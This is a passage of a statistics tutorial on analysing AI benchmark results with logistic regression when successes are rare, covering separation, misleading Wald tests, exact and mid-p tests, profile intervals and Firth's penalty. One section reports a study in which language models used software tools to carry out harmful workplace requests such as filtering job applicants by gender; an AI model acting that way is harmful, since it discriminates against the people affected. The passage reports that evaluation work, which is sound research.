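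The ratio also falls if the researcher tried other features before settling on these four. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid in Relation to Histopathologically Confirmed Appendiceal Perforation in Children* reports 27 events and three predictors, a nominal ratio of 9. It also reports that one of those predictors was chosen from four candidates using the same data. Counting those four and the other two predictors makes six candidates, which lowers the ratio to 4.5. If the four benchmark features were the best of ten, 12 successes amount to 1.2 per candidate.

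Fitting all four predictors and keeping only the significant ones can drop important confounders, and it makes the remaining p-values too small and the intervals too narrow. Greenland and colleagues advise against it for these reasons. It is better to choose one main predictor before looking at the results, or to combine related features, such as program length and number of function calls, into one measure of difficulty. Even then, with 6 successes in each of two groups of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the odds ratio extends a factor of 3.2 on either side of the estimate.

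## What happens when a model solves nothing, or only one kind of task?

Maximum likelihood gives a usable odds ratio only if each group of tasks contains at least one success and one failure. Weak models' results on hard benchmarks often don't meet this condition, but software usually prints a number anyway. If a model solves a few short tasks and no long ones, the estimated odds ratio is infinite. If it solves nothing, the data contain no information about the odds ratio.

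### Complete and quasi-complete separation

Albert and Anderson (1984) worked out when a logistic regression has finite estimates. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, use the same three categories. They depend on the score a + bx, which is positive when the predicted probability of success is above one half:

- **Complete separation:** some choice of coefficients gives every success a positive score and every failure a negative one.
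- **Quasi-complete separation:** no choice does that, but some choice gives every success a score of zero or more and every failure a score of zero or less, with some scores exactly zero and others not.
- **Overlap:** no choice does either.

All the estimates are finite only when there is overlap.

Suppose a model solves tasks that take a human 2, 4 and 7 minutes and fails those that take 12, 20 and 45. The score "10 minus human time" separates the results completely. If the model also solves one 10-minute task and fails another, both have a score of zero and the separation is quasi-complete.

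For a yes/no feature, one empty cell in the two-by-two table means quasi-complete separation. DeepSeek V4 Flash's results in the finite-element benchmark are an example, because the model never succeeded without helper functions.

### Five short tasks and no long ones

| Invented example | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 5 | 45 |
| Long tasks | 0 | 50 |

The odds ratio is (5 × 50)/(45 × 0), which is infinite. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate because, with the predicted success rate on short tasks held at the observed 10%, a larger odds ratio always fits the data better.

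| Odds ratio | Slope b | Predicted success rate on long tasks | Probability of 50 failures on long tasks | Log likelihood of all 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.5% | −21.522 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1% | 57.6% | −16.807 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.11% | 94.6% | −16.310 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.011% | 99.4% | −16.260 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.00001% | 99.9994% | −16.254 |

Each time the slope gets steeper, the predicted success rate on long tasks moves closer to the observed rate of zero, so the likelihood rises. It approaches an upper limit but never reaches it, so no finite slope maximizes the likelihood.

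The data can still distinguish between small odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 fits much worse than 10, even if the shared success rate is lowered to 5% to improve the fit (a log likelihood of −19.852). But the data can hardly distinguish 1,000 from 1,000,000. The estimate is also fragile, since a single success on a long task would lower it from infinity to 5.4.

Separation can easily arise by chance when successes are few. If length has no effect and the two groups are equally large, the probability that all the successes fall in one group is 24% with three successes and 0.1% with ten. In *Randomization-Based Inference for MCP-Mod*, Pin, Bretz and colleagues (2025) simulated a drug trial with a placebo and three doses, none of which had any effect. Complete separation occurred in 18% of trials with 49 patients, 3.4% of those with 98 and none of those with 490.

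### No successes at all

If the model solves none of the 100 tasks, the formula gives 0/0. Success rates of one in a million on both kinds of task would fit these results almost perfectly, with an odds ratio of 1. Rates of one in a million on short tasks and one in a billion on long ones would also fit almost perfectly, with an odds ratio of 1,000, as would the reverse, with an odds ratio of 0.001. For any fixed slope, the log likelihood rises towards zero, its highest possible value, as the intercept falls towards minus infinity.

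When a model solves no tasks, the data meet the formal definition of complete separation, because a negative intercept gives every failure a negative score and there are no successes that need a positive one. The intercept separates the data without using the feature.

Rusch and colleagues' software can distinguish the two cases by computing the recession cone, the set of directions in which the coefficients can move forever without lowering the likelihood. When all five successes are on short tasks, the intercept falls and the slope rises by the same amount in the only such direction. With no successes, the cone includes directions in which the slope rises, falls or stays the same. The first dataset therefore shows the sign of the association in the sample but puts no upper limit on its size, while the second doesn't show the sign or limit the size.

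A model that solves every task causes the same problem in reverse, with an intercept that rises towards plus infinity.

### What the software prints

Most software adjusts the coefficients in steps and stops when the fit barely changes. On the invented table with five successes, each step adds about 1 to the slope. With its default settings, R stops after 19 steps at a slope of about 18.4, an odds ratio of about 95 million. A stricter stopping rule would give a larger slope.

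The standard error is about 2,500 because it contains the reciprocal of the predicted number of successes on long tasks, which by then is about 0.00000016. Dividing 18.4 by 2,500 gives a Wald statistic close to zero and a p-value of 0.99. Likelihood-ratio and exact tests of the same table give far smaller p-values. R doesn't print a warning, because a predicted success rate of about one in a billion is still too far from zero to trigger one.

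Rusch and colleagues show the same pattern in real data. In a survey of 659 people about trips to a lake in Texas, everyone who had paid the annual user fee had visited the lake. R estimated a coefficient of 15.98 for the fee, with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, and gave no warning. In data on 6,544 Ohio voters, none of the 757 people whose household's party affiliation was unknown had voted in the 2004 general election. The p-value for that category was 0.84, and R again gave no warning. An analyst who looked only at p-values would have discarded one of the best predictors in each dataset.

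Software packages differ in what they do about separation:

- SAS and SPSS look for predicted probabilities close to 1 during the fitting. SAS may warn that the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist, but it prints the results anyway. Its check often misses quasi-complete separation.
- Stata names the predictor responsible. By default, it then removes both that predictor and the observations it predicts perfectly, and fits the regression to the rest. On the invented table, that would leave only the 50 short tasks and no estimate for length.
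- R's standard function may warn that the fitting did not converge or that some fitted probabilities were "numerically 0 or 1". The warnings appear only while the function runs, and a later summary of the regression omits them.

R's behaviour is especially risky for anyone who fits one regression per model in a script and collects the coefficients in a table, because the table won't include any warnings R gave.

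### The Project Euler output

Roberts and colleagues published this kind of output for the 72 Project Euler tasks released after the training cutoff. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5-Turbo solved any of these tasks, and every number in the output follows from that.

| Output | Printed value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood | 0 | The predicted probability of success is practically zero for every task, so the 72 failures have a probability of practically 1 |
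| Constant, as odds | 0.000 | The intercept has fallen until the predicted odds round to zero |
| Odds ratio for GitHub presence | 1.000 | The slope started at zero, and identical results gave the software no reason to change it |
| 95% interval | 0 to infinity | The standard error is enormous |
| p-value | 1.000 | A slope of zero divided by any standard error is zero |
| Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra coefficients | 6 | The penalty is 2 for each of the three coefficients, and there is no misfit to add |

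The odds ratio of 1.000 therefore comes from the slope the fit started with and is not evidence of "no association". A different starting slope would have given a different odds ratio and an equally good fit. The two models' columns are identical to the last digit, as they would be for any two models that solved nothing.

The odds ratios of 1.000 printed for GPT-4 on Project Euler after the cutoff are misleading if taken at face value. They would mean that difficulty had stopped mattering, just as much as that copies on GitHub had stopped helping. Before the cutoff, the odds ratio for difficulty was 0.145, so GPT-4 did much worse on harder tasks. On Codeforces, where it did have successes after the cutoff, difficulty still had a strong effect.

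Roberts and colleagues report no statistically significant association between GitHub presence and the GPT models' performance after the cutoff. That is true for Project Euler, but its data could not have produced a significant association. Fitting one regression to all the tasks and testing whether the slope changed at the cutoff would not help, because the slope after the cutoff would still be undetermined.

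Roberts and colleagues report the zero pass rate in their text and in a figure caption. It shows that the models were bad at giving correct answers to these later tasks without running any code, although a true success rate of up to about 4% remains plausible. Success rates probably fell from those on earlier tasks, but we cannot tell from the zeros whether this is because the models had memorised the earlier tasks or because the later ones were harder. The two zeros are also not independent, since both models attempted the same 72 tasks.

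### How to diagnose separation

For a yes/no feature, an analyst only needs to look for empty cells in the two-by-two table. For a single measured feature, comparing ranges is enough. For example, length separates the results if the longest task a model solved is shorter than the shortest one it failed.

With several features, these checks can miss separation. Suppose a model's results depend on length and on the number of function calls as follows:

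| Invented example | Few calls | Many calls |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 3 of 3 solved | 2 of 40 solved |
| Long tasks | 2 of 40 solved | 0 of 17 solved |

Neither task length nor the number of calls separates successes from failures by itself. The model solved 5 of 43 short tasks and 2 of 57 long ones, and likewise 5 of 43 tasks with few calls and 2 of 57 with many. But if each task gets one point for being short and one for having few calls, minus one, then all tasks with a positive score are successes and all those with a negative score are failures. Tasks that score zero include both, so the separation is quasi-complete, and both slopes are infinite.

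Rusch and colleagues recommend checking for such combinations with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum under constraints. One version considers coefficients between −1 and 1 that give every success a score of at least zero and every failure a score of at most zero. It chooses the ones that push the scores as far from zero as possible in total. If the best coefficients are all zero, the results overlap. Otherwise, the nonzero coefficients are the ones that diverge. For the table with five successes, the best coefficients are an intercept of −1 and a slope of 1.

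Two R packages run such checks. Rusch and colleagues call detectseparation the most reliable one available before their own, divoRce, which also identifies the observations responsible and can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A full diagnosis of the Ohio data took about 35 minutes on a laptop, but a quick check of another regression on the same voters took less than a second. The checks should be practical for a benchmark with a few hundred tasks.

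The check is better than looking for strange output, because separated data sometimes give normal-looking estimates and overlapping data sometimes trigger warnings. When Rusch and colleagues refitted the lake survey with a regression for the logarithm of the probability instead of the log odds, the fee's coefficient was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08. Those numbers look normal, but the data were still separated, and R issued 30 warnings. In another dataset, R warned about fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 although the data overlapped.

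Knowing which observations cause separation also helps an analyst decide how to handle it. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026), which sets out the theory behind divoRce, includes a survey on sharing health data in which 4 of the 300 respondents caused the separation. All four gave their knowledge of the subject the highest rating, had little trust in their insurer and were in the category least willing to share their data. The separation disappeared in a simpler regression that did not let the effect of trust vary with knowledge. Simplifying the regression this way is reasonable if the analyst has a reason other than getting the software to converge.

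### Dropping the models with no events

Firth's method gives finite estimates from separated data, and *Please Reach Out* (2026) uses it in a study with one regression per language model. Other 2026 studies changed the data or the regression instead, or left the fit as it was. Each choice changes what the regression estimates.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models would use software tools to carry out harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out job applicants by gender. Each model faced 6,480 combinations of scenario, language, social pressure and system prompt. Bonás and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression in which the "event" was a harmful action, each model had its own intercept, and all models shared the same slopes. They left out Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 because these models never took a harmful action.

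In this design, dropping the three models that never caused harm does not bias the slopes. Their intercepts would fall towards minus infinity and fit their results perfectly whatever the slopes were, so these models have no influence on the shared odds ratios. The regression therefore estimates how language and prompt change the odds of harm among models that sometimes cause it. Replacing a system prompt that urged ethical caution with a neutral one multiplied those odds by 11.5 (95% interval 6.5 to 20.1).

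That figure does not describe the three dropped models, each of which took no harmful action in 3,240 trials with the neutral prompt. Dropping them would also raise the average rates. Across all 30 models, the models took harmful actions in 2.8% of trials with the ethical prompt and 13.6% with the neutral one. Across the remaining 27, the rates would be about 3.1% and 15.2%. Bonás and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping all 30 models in their main comparison of languages, where many tie at a rate of zero, and treating the regression as supplementary.

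Omitting a model matters more when each model has its own regression, as in most studies of code generation. There is then no shared slope to use for the omitted model, so the effect of length on its success is unknown. If a study reports just the models with enough successes, its conclusions apply only to stronger models.

### Dropping the predictor that separates

In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied which habits of reasoning precede answers that match a social stereotype. They labelled 125,487 pieces of reasoning from two Qwen3 models and regressed biased answers on the labels. About 900 answers were biased, which would normally be plenty. But one label, for reasoning that acknowledges the possibility of bias, predicted the outcome almost perfectly in a subset of the data, and the regression did not converge stably.

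Ramineni and colleagues compared their original regression with two others, one that penalized large coefficients and one that left out the label that caused the problem. The coefficient for "overthinking", their strongest predictor, was about 2.06 in all three. They chose the regression without the label as their main one because it converged and gave valid p-values, and explained the choice in an appendix.

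The comparison is good evidence that removing the label for acknowledging bias did not distort the result for overthinking. But without that label, the main regression shows only which other behaviours predict biased answers, and the removed label may be among the most informative.

Rusch and colleagues advise against this remedy because it knowingly leaves out a strong predictor, and the remaining predictors can absorb its effect. The invented table with five successes shows how. Suppose the tasks also have a difficulty rating, which makes no difference once length is known:

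| Invented example | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 4 of 40 solved | 1 of 10 solved |
| Long tasks | 0 of 10 solved | 0 of 40 solved |

Among short tasks, the model solves 10% of both the easy and the hard ones, so the odds ratio for easy tasks is 1. Overall, it solves 4 of 50 easy tasks and 1 of 50 hard ones, so a regression without length gives an odds ratio of 4.3, an association due entirely to omitting length.

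By default, Stata avoids this error by dropping the long tasks along with the length variable. The odds ratio for difficulty is then 1, but it applies only to short tasks. The analyst still has to report that the model failed every long task.

### Reporting the fit unaltered

The last option is to leave a separated regression as it is. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) did this in its simulations. Separation often occurred even though the software reported convergence, and the paper kept all the converged fits.

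They had a better reason to do so than most users of logistic regression, because they wanted a risk difference, the difference between two probabilities. Predicted probabilities can converge even when a slope does not. In the invented table with five successes, the predicted success rates are 10% for short tasks and practically 0% for long ones, so the difference is 10 percentage points wherever the software stops iterating. The unaltered fit reasonably describes how much the success rates differed in this sample.

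The fit does not show how strongly length affects the odds, because the printed slope depends on when the fitting algorithm stops. The prediction of 0% is also overconfident, since 50 failures cannot show that the model would never solve a long task. Rusch and colleagues accept using the unmodified fit for prediction, but warn against relying on Wald tests.

For Project Euler, even this limited use helps little. The unaltered fit predicts that the models will fail every later task, which the count of 0 out of 72 already suggests, and its slopes contain no information.

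## Which p-values and intervals can be trusted?

The invented table with 5 successes on 50 short tasks and none on 50 long ones gives no finite odds ratio, but it is still evidence about whether length matters. The p-values below all come from this table, and how strong the evidence looks depends on the test.

| Test | p-value | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.99 | 0.2% |
| Likelihood-ratio | 0.007 | 8.8% |
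| Pearson's chi-square | 0.022 | 4.3% |
| Fisher's exact | 0.056 | 0.7% |
| Mid-p | 0.028 | 2.1% |
| Barnard's | 0.024 | 5% at most |
| Boschloo's | 0.035 | 5% at most |

The false-positive rate is the chance of a p-value below 0.05 when length makes no difference. Ideally it would be close to 5% but no higher. Each exact percentage is the total probability of all the tables that would count as significant, assuming the model has a 5% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks.

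The first three p-values take little arithmetic:

- **Wald:** The statistic is practically zero, because R's standard error of about 2,500 is far larger than its slope of 18.4.
- **Likelihood-ratio:** The log likelihood is −16.254 with length in the regression and −19.852 without it. Twice the difference is 7.19, well above the threshold of 3.84.
- **Pearson's chi-square:** If length made no difference, each group should have 2.5 successes and 47.5 failures. Squaring the four gaps between observed and expected counts, dividing each by its expected count and adding them up gives 5.26.

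### The Hauck-Donner effect

The Wald test fails here because the standard error grows faster than the slope. *Wald's Test as Applied to Hypotheses in Logit Analysis* (Hauck and Donner, 1977) showed that the Wald statistic falls back towards zero once the estimated slope is far enough from zero, so the test can miss a very strong effect.

Their example compared two groups of 100, one of which had 25 successes. In *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, Yee (2020) varied the number of successes in the other group. The table gives the squared Wald statistic, which is on the same scale as the likelihood-ratio statistic.

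| Successes in the second group | Odds ratio | Wald statistic, squared | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 9 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| 91 | 30 | 66.4 | 99.1 |
| 95 | 57 | 61.9 | 117.0 |
| 99 | 297 | 30.5 | 142.0 |

As successes rise from 91 to 99, failures drop from 9 to 1. One term in the squared standard error is the reciprocal of the number of failures, and it rises from 0.11 to 1, while the log odds ratio rises only from 3.4 to 5.7. The likelihood-ratio statistic keeps growing because it compares how well two regressions fit and doesn't use a standard error.

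All the results in that table are overwhelmingly significant, but the same thing happens with realistic counts. One more success without helper functions would have cut Muse Glimmer 30B's odds ratio in the finite-element benchmark from 28.5 to 13.5 but left the unsquared Wald statistic at 2.98. The likelihood-ratio statistic would have fallen from 15.6 to 11.9.

Yee proved that the effect can occur in a two-by-two table only if the log odds ratio is at least 2 in absolute value, an odds ratio above about 7.4 or below about 0.14. Adding tasks in the same proportions makes the Wald statistic larger but doesn't change where it starts to fall. Adding tasks only to the group with the nearly empty cell can help.

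The effect also occurs in regressions with several predictors. In a bird dataset with 67 cases, Yee found a p-value of 0.02 for one predictor with the Wald test and 0.001 with the likelihood-ratio test. In data on the bitterness of wines, the p-value for one coefficient was 1.00 with the Wald test and 0.006 with the likelihood-ratio test.

The hdeff function in the R package VGAM checks each coefficient for the Hauck-Donner effect. A regression with a single coefficient can also be checked roughly by hand, because Yee showed that when the effect is present, the squared Wald statistic is less than about three fifths of the likelihood-ratio statistic. For Muse Glimmer 30B, the ratio is 0.57. In such cases, Yee recommends using likelihood-ratio tests or computing the standard error as if the coefficient were zero.

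### When the likelihood-ratio test is too optimistic

That advice solves the Hauck-Donner problem, but with very small counts the chi-square curve behind the likelihood-ratio test is inaccurate too.

Suppose successes are rare and all s of them fall in one of two equally large groups. The likelihood-ratio statistic is then about 2s·log(2), or 1.39 per success. If length makes no difference, the probability that all s successes fall in the same group is about 2 × (1/2)ˢ. The chi-square distribution gives a much smaller probability, as the table shows for groups of 50.

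| Invented example: successes on short tasks, none on long | Likelihood-ratio p | Fisher's exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.12 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

When there are only three successes and all of them fall in the same group, the likelihood-ratio test gives a significant result, even though this split happens by chance about one time in four. This case alone accounts for more than a third of the test's 8.8% false-positive rate. A likelihood-ratio p-value just under 0.05 is therefore very weak evidence when a model has only a few successes.

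### Fisher's exact test and the mid-p-value

Fisher's exact test computes its p-value by counting instead of using the chi-square curve. It holds fixed the number of tasks in each group and the total number of successes, and counts the ways those successes could have been distributed among the groups.

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose which 5 of the 100 tasks the model solves. In 2,118,760 of them, all five are short. If length makes no difference, every choice is equally likely, so the probability of the observed split is 0.028. The opposite split, with all five successes on long tasks, is equally extreme and equally likely. Adding the two probabilities gives a p-value of 0.056.

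This p-value is correct for a total of five successes, but Fisher's test is conservative here, meaning that its actual false-positive rate is lower than the nominal 5%. Five successes can split between two equal groups only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, in either direction, with p-values of 0.056, 0.36 and 1. The test therefore can't reach significance, however strong the effect is. Six successes are enough, but only if all six fall in the same group.

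Because counts change in whole steps, the p-value can also jump when the data barely change. Suppose the benchmark had one more long task and the model failed it. The opposite split would then be slightly more likely than the observed one (0.030 against 0.027). Some software, including R, adds up the probabilities of only those results that are no more likely than the observed one. It would therefore leave out the opposite split, and the p-value would drop from 0.056 to 0.027. Dupont, who drew attention to this instability, suggested doubling the one-sided p-value instead, which here gives 0.053.

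The mid-p-value is a compromise that counts only half the probability of results exactly as extreme as the observed one. For the table with five successes, it is half of 0.056, or 0.028. Its false-positive rate is below the nominal 5% in the example above, but unlike Fisher's test, it does not guarantee a rate below 5% in every case.

Fisher's test can be conservative even without empty cells. The weaker model in the first section succeeded on 6 of 100 short tasks and 4 of 100 long ones. For these data, the Wald and likelihood-ratio tests both give a p-value of 0.52 and the mid-p-value is 0.54, while Fisher's test gives 0.75.

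Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, found a similar spread when comparing 1 success in 10 with 5 in 10. The p-values were 0.049 for the likelihood-ratio test, 0.051 for Pearson's, 0.076 for mid-p and 0.141 for Fisher's.

### Should the number of successes be held fixed?

Barnard's and Boschloo's tests are also exact, but they don't hold the total number of successes fixed. They account for every result the model could have produced on the benchmark, including those with more or fewer successes.

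Suppose the model solves all of three short tasks and none of three long ones. Fisher's test fixes the total number of successes at three. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six tasks, and two are this extreme, so p = 0.10. If the total isn't fixed, the probability depends on r, the unknown success rate that both groups share if length makes no difference. The two extreme results together have probability 2r³(1 − r)³, which is largest at r = 1/2, where it equals 2/64, or 0.031. Barnard's and Boschloo's tests both use this largest value as the p-value, so that they are valid whatever the true rate is.

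Boschloo's and Barnard's tests use different rankings to determine which results are at least as extreme as the observed one. Boschloo's test ranks results by their Fisher p-value, while the version of Barnard's test used here ranks them by Pearson's statistic. Boschloo's p-value can never be larger than Fisher's, so Boschloo's test detects every difference that Fisher's does and sometimes more, with the same limit on the false-positive rate.

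Statisticians have argued for decades about when to use Fisher's test. One objection is that it doesn't match how researchers collect data. A benchmark fixes the numbers of short and long tasks, but not how many the model will solve. As Choi and colleagues recount, Pearson and Kempthorne thought Fisher's test was appropriate only when the study design fixes both totals. Barnard argued for treating the groups as separate samples whenever each has its own constant probability of success, which is a reasonable description of a benchmark with two kinds of task.

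Fixing the total also loses information. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* puts the loss at up to 26%, and describes unconditional tests as generally less conservative and more powerful than conditional ones.

Defenders of Fisher's test reply that the total number of successes shows how hard the benchmark is for the model but gives almost no information about whether short tasks are easier than long ones. Choi and colleagues compare this total to a sample size. Researchers funded to study 200 patients treat that number as fixed in their analysis, even though they might have received no funding and studied nobody. Choi and colleagues find that fixing the number of successes often loses practically no information, and they attribute the test's conservatism mainly to the small number of possible counts.

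The six-task example shows what the defenders find suspicious. When r is one half, the chance of exactly three successes is 20/64, and multiplying this by Fisher's 0.10 gives the unconditional p-value of 0.031. The p-value is smaller only because the model might have solved some other number of tasks, and it's not obvious why that should count as evidence about length.

The unconditional tests can also be stricter than necessary because they use the worst-case success rate. For the table with five successes, the probability in Boschloo's test is 0.018 at the observed success rate of 5%. It reaches 0.035, the reported p-value, only at much higher rates, which the data nearly rule out.

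The mid-p-value is often close to the p-values from unconditional tests, as it is here (0.028 against 0.024 and 0.035). The same is true when researchers test each task in two versions and compare the paired results. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* gives a medical example in which the mid-p-value was 0.039 and the exact unconditional p-value was 0.035, but the exact conditional p-value was 0.070. It advises against ever reporting the exact conditional test for paired data.

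For a yes/no feature and few successes, mid-p is a sensible default because it is easy to compute and does not depend on worst-case rates. Boschloo's test is better if a strict limit on false positives is important. Researchers should choose the test before seeing the results, because the p-values for this table fall on both sides of 0.05 and anyone who tries several tests can report whichever conclusion they prefer.

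### Exact logistic regression

Exact logistic regression extends Fisher's approach to measured features and to several predictors. It relies on sufficient statistics, which are summaries that contain all the information in the data about the coefficients. In the regression log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx, there are two:

- the total number of successes, which carries the information about the intercept a;
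- the sum of x over the tasks the model solved, which carries the information about the slope b once the total is known.

Holding the number of solved tasks fixed removes the unknown intercept. If b is zero, every set of that many tasks is then equally likely to be the set the model solved.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, ranked from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), and a model solves tasks 1, 2 and 4. The sum of the ranks is 7. Of the 120 ways to choose three tasks from ten, two have a sum of 7 or less (tasks 1, 2 and 3, and tasks 1, 2 and 4). Another two have a sum of 26 or more, which is as far above the average of 16.5 as 7 is below it. The p-value is therefore 4/120, or 0.033.

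The model failed task 3 and solved task 4, so these results overlap and maximum likelihood gives a finite odds ratio of 0.28 per rank. But the standard output can be unreliable even when the estimate is finite. Here the usual tests give very different p-values, 0.14 for the Wald test and 0.007 for the likelihood-ratio test. The exact p-value is between them.

To adjust for a second feature, the analyst also holds fixed the sum of that feature over the solved tasks. This often makes the method uninformative. Suppose the reference solutions for the ten tasks have 8, 11, 15, 17, 24, 31, 42, 55, 73 and 98 lines. The solved tasks have 8 + 11 + 17 = 36 lines in total, and no other set of three adds up to 36. The distribution is then degenerate, meaning that the observed dataset is the only possible one. Its probability and the p-value are both 1, whatever the true effect of difficulty.

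The analyst could replace the line counts with two categories, such as under 20 lines and 20 or more. All three solved tasks are among the four in the shorter category, so there are four possible datasets. This makes the calculation possible but uninformative, because the smallest two-sided p-value that four datasets allow is 0.5. The two categories also adjust for length less well than the line counts do.

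The regressions on Project Euler would probably have run into this problem, because they adjusted for difficulty and a count of GitHub mentions that can take many values. The models solved none of the 72 later tasks, so only one dataset is possible there even without adjustment. An exact test gives p = 1 and an interval from zero to infinity, which correctly reflects the lack of information.

Computation is another limit. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 12 solved tasks from 200. Software can count how many sets produce each sum without listing them all, but the time and memory needed still grow quickly with the number of successes and predictors. The method is most useful for small datasets with one or two predictors that take only a few values.

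Exact tests also treat results as independent, so they don't solve the problem of repeated attempts at the same few tasks.

### Intervals that match the tests

A confidence interval contains the odds ratios that a test would not reject, so each test has its own kind of interval. The Wald interval is useless when the standard error is 2,500.

A profile-likelihood interval uses the likelihood-ratio test instead. The software fixes the slope at a trial value, finds the best intercept for it and records the log likelihood. It repeats this for other slopes, and the interval contains those whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This limit is half the test's cutoff of 3.84 because the test doubles the difference in log likelihood. With several predictors, the software refits all the other coefficients at each step.

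This works even if the estimate is infinite. For the table with five successes, the log likelihood approaches −16.254, so the interval includes every odds ratio with a log likelihood above −18.175.

| Invented example: 5 of 50 against 0 of 50 | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to infinity |
| Profile likelihood | 2.3 to infinity |
| Mid-p | 1.3 to infinity |
| Exact | 0.95 to infinity |

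None of the methods can give an upper limit, because no long task was solved. The lower limits matter most, and they differ by method. Some imply at least twice the odds, while others allow for no association. Like its test, the profile interval is too optimistic with so few successes, but it is still much better than the Wald interval and is built into most statistical packages.

Software for exact methods often also reports a finite estimate, the odds ratio at which a result this extreme would have a probability of one half. Here it is 7.2. Firth's method also has its own p-values and intervals.

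### An interval on the wrong scale

Even a good method can produce a nonsensical interval if the analyst mixes up odds ratios and their logarithms. In the main text of their 2023 preprint, Roberts and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.145 for the effect of difficulty on GPT-4's success on earlier Project Euler tasks, with an interval from −0.171 to 0.460 and a p-value of 0.000. An odds ratio can't be negative, and the preprint's appendix and the conference version both give an interval of 0.104 to 0.196.

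The faulty interval appears to apply the standard error of the *logarithm* of the odds ratio to the odds ratio itself. It is centred on the odds ratio, 0.145, and extends 0.3155 on each side, which is 1.96 times 0.161. If 0.161 is the standard error of the logarithm, the reported p-value fits. The logarithm of 0.145 is −1.931, and dividing it by 0.161 gives −12, so the p-value should round to 0.000.

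The row for GitHub presence confirms this. It has an odds ratio of 1.478, an interval of 1.206 to 1.749 and a p-value of 0.005. The same reconstruction gives a standard error of 0.139 and a Wald statistic of 2.82, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.005. The table apparently converted the coefficients to odds ratios but left their standard errors on the log scale:

0.145 ± 1.96 × 0.161 = −0.171 to 0.461

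The correct calculation finds the ends of the interval on the log scale and only then converts them:

exp(−1.931 ± 1.96 × 0.161) = 0.106 to 0.199

This is close to the published 0.104 to 0.196 but doesn't match it exactly. The published interval also extends slightly further below the estimate than above it on the log scale, where a Wald interval would be symmetric. Roberts and colleagues therefore probably used profile likelihood for the corrected version.

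This mistake is easy to make. In a programming question titled *exponentiating ci in stargazer*, a user of an R package for formatting tables reports getting negative intervals after setting it to exponentiate only the coefficients. The preprint does not identify the software used to produce its faulty table, however.

The mistake didn't change the conclusion about difficulty, since both intervals exclude 1. It could be much more misleading for a large odds ratio based on few successes. For Muse Glimmer 30B, the same mistake would turn an interval of 3.2 to 257 into one of 26.3 to 30.7. A reader could easily miss the error because the interval has no negative numbers, and an extremely uncertain estimate would look precise.

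The delta rule is a legitimate way to calculate an odds ratio's standard error: it multiplies the standard error of the logarithm by the odds ratio. But Sribney and Wiggins, in *Standard errors, confidence intervals, and significance tests*, a guide to the statistics package Stata, recommend against building the interval from it. The logarithm of an odds ratio usually follows a normal distribution more closely than the odds ratio itself, and an interval calculated on the log scale and converted back can never include negative odds ratios. With the delta rule, Muse Glimmer 30B's interval would run from −34 to 91.

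## What do penalties and priors change?

If a model solves 5 of 50 short tasks and 0 of 50 long ones, maximum likelihood gives no finite odds ratio. A penalty solves this by lowering the score of extreme coefficients, so that a larger slope no longer always scores higher. The Bayesian equivalent is a prior, a probability distribution that the analyst assigns to the coefficients before seeing the results. The most probable coefficients given the results are those that maximize a penalized likelihood.

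With a penalty or a prior, the estimate becomes finite because the analyst has added information that is not in the benchmark results. With only five successes, that information largely determines the size of the estimated effect.

### Half a success and half a failure

David Firth proposed the most common penalty in 1993. Firth's method maximizes

log L + ½ log det I

where L is the likelihood and det I is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients.

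For a yes/no feature, the determinant is simple. If the model succeeds with probability p₁ on n₁ short tasks and p₂ on n₂ long ones, then

det I = n₁p₁(1 − p₁) × n₂p₂(1 − p₂)

Half the logarithm of this is ½ log p₁ + ½ log(1 − p₁) + ½ log p₂ + ½ log(1 − p₂), plus a constant. The log likelihood is A log p₁ + B log(1 − p₁) + C log p₂ + D log(1 − p₂), where A to D are the four counts in the table. Adding the two increases each count by ½, so Firth's method gives the ordinary odds ratio of the table with these increased counts.

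The extra half also cancels most of the small-sample bias. In a group with m successes and f failures, it raises the estimated log odds by about 1/(2m) − 1/(2f), the negative of the bias formula derived earlier.

For the invented table with five successes, the result is

(5.5 × 50.5)/(45.5 × 0.5) = 12.2

The penalized likelihood-ratio test compares the penalized fits with and without length, using the same penalty in both. Its p-value is 0.023, close to the mid-p-value of 0.028 for the same table. Its false-positive rate, calculated the same way as for the earlier tests, is 4.3%. But the test can still overstate the evidence when there are very few successes. Four successes on short tasks and none on long ones would give p = 0.0499, although four successes would all fall in one group by chance about one time in eight.

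The odds ratio of 12.2 looks much more precise than it is:

| Invented example: 5 of 50 against 0 of 50 | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, profile interval | infinite | 2.3 to infinity |
| Firth's method, profile interval | 12.2 | 1.3 to 1,620 |
| Firth's method, Wald interval | 12.2 | 0.66 to 227 |

The data are compatible with anything from almost no association to an odds ratio of 1,620, and that upper limit exists only because of the penalty. A single success on a long task would lower the estimated odds ratio from 12.2 to 4.0.

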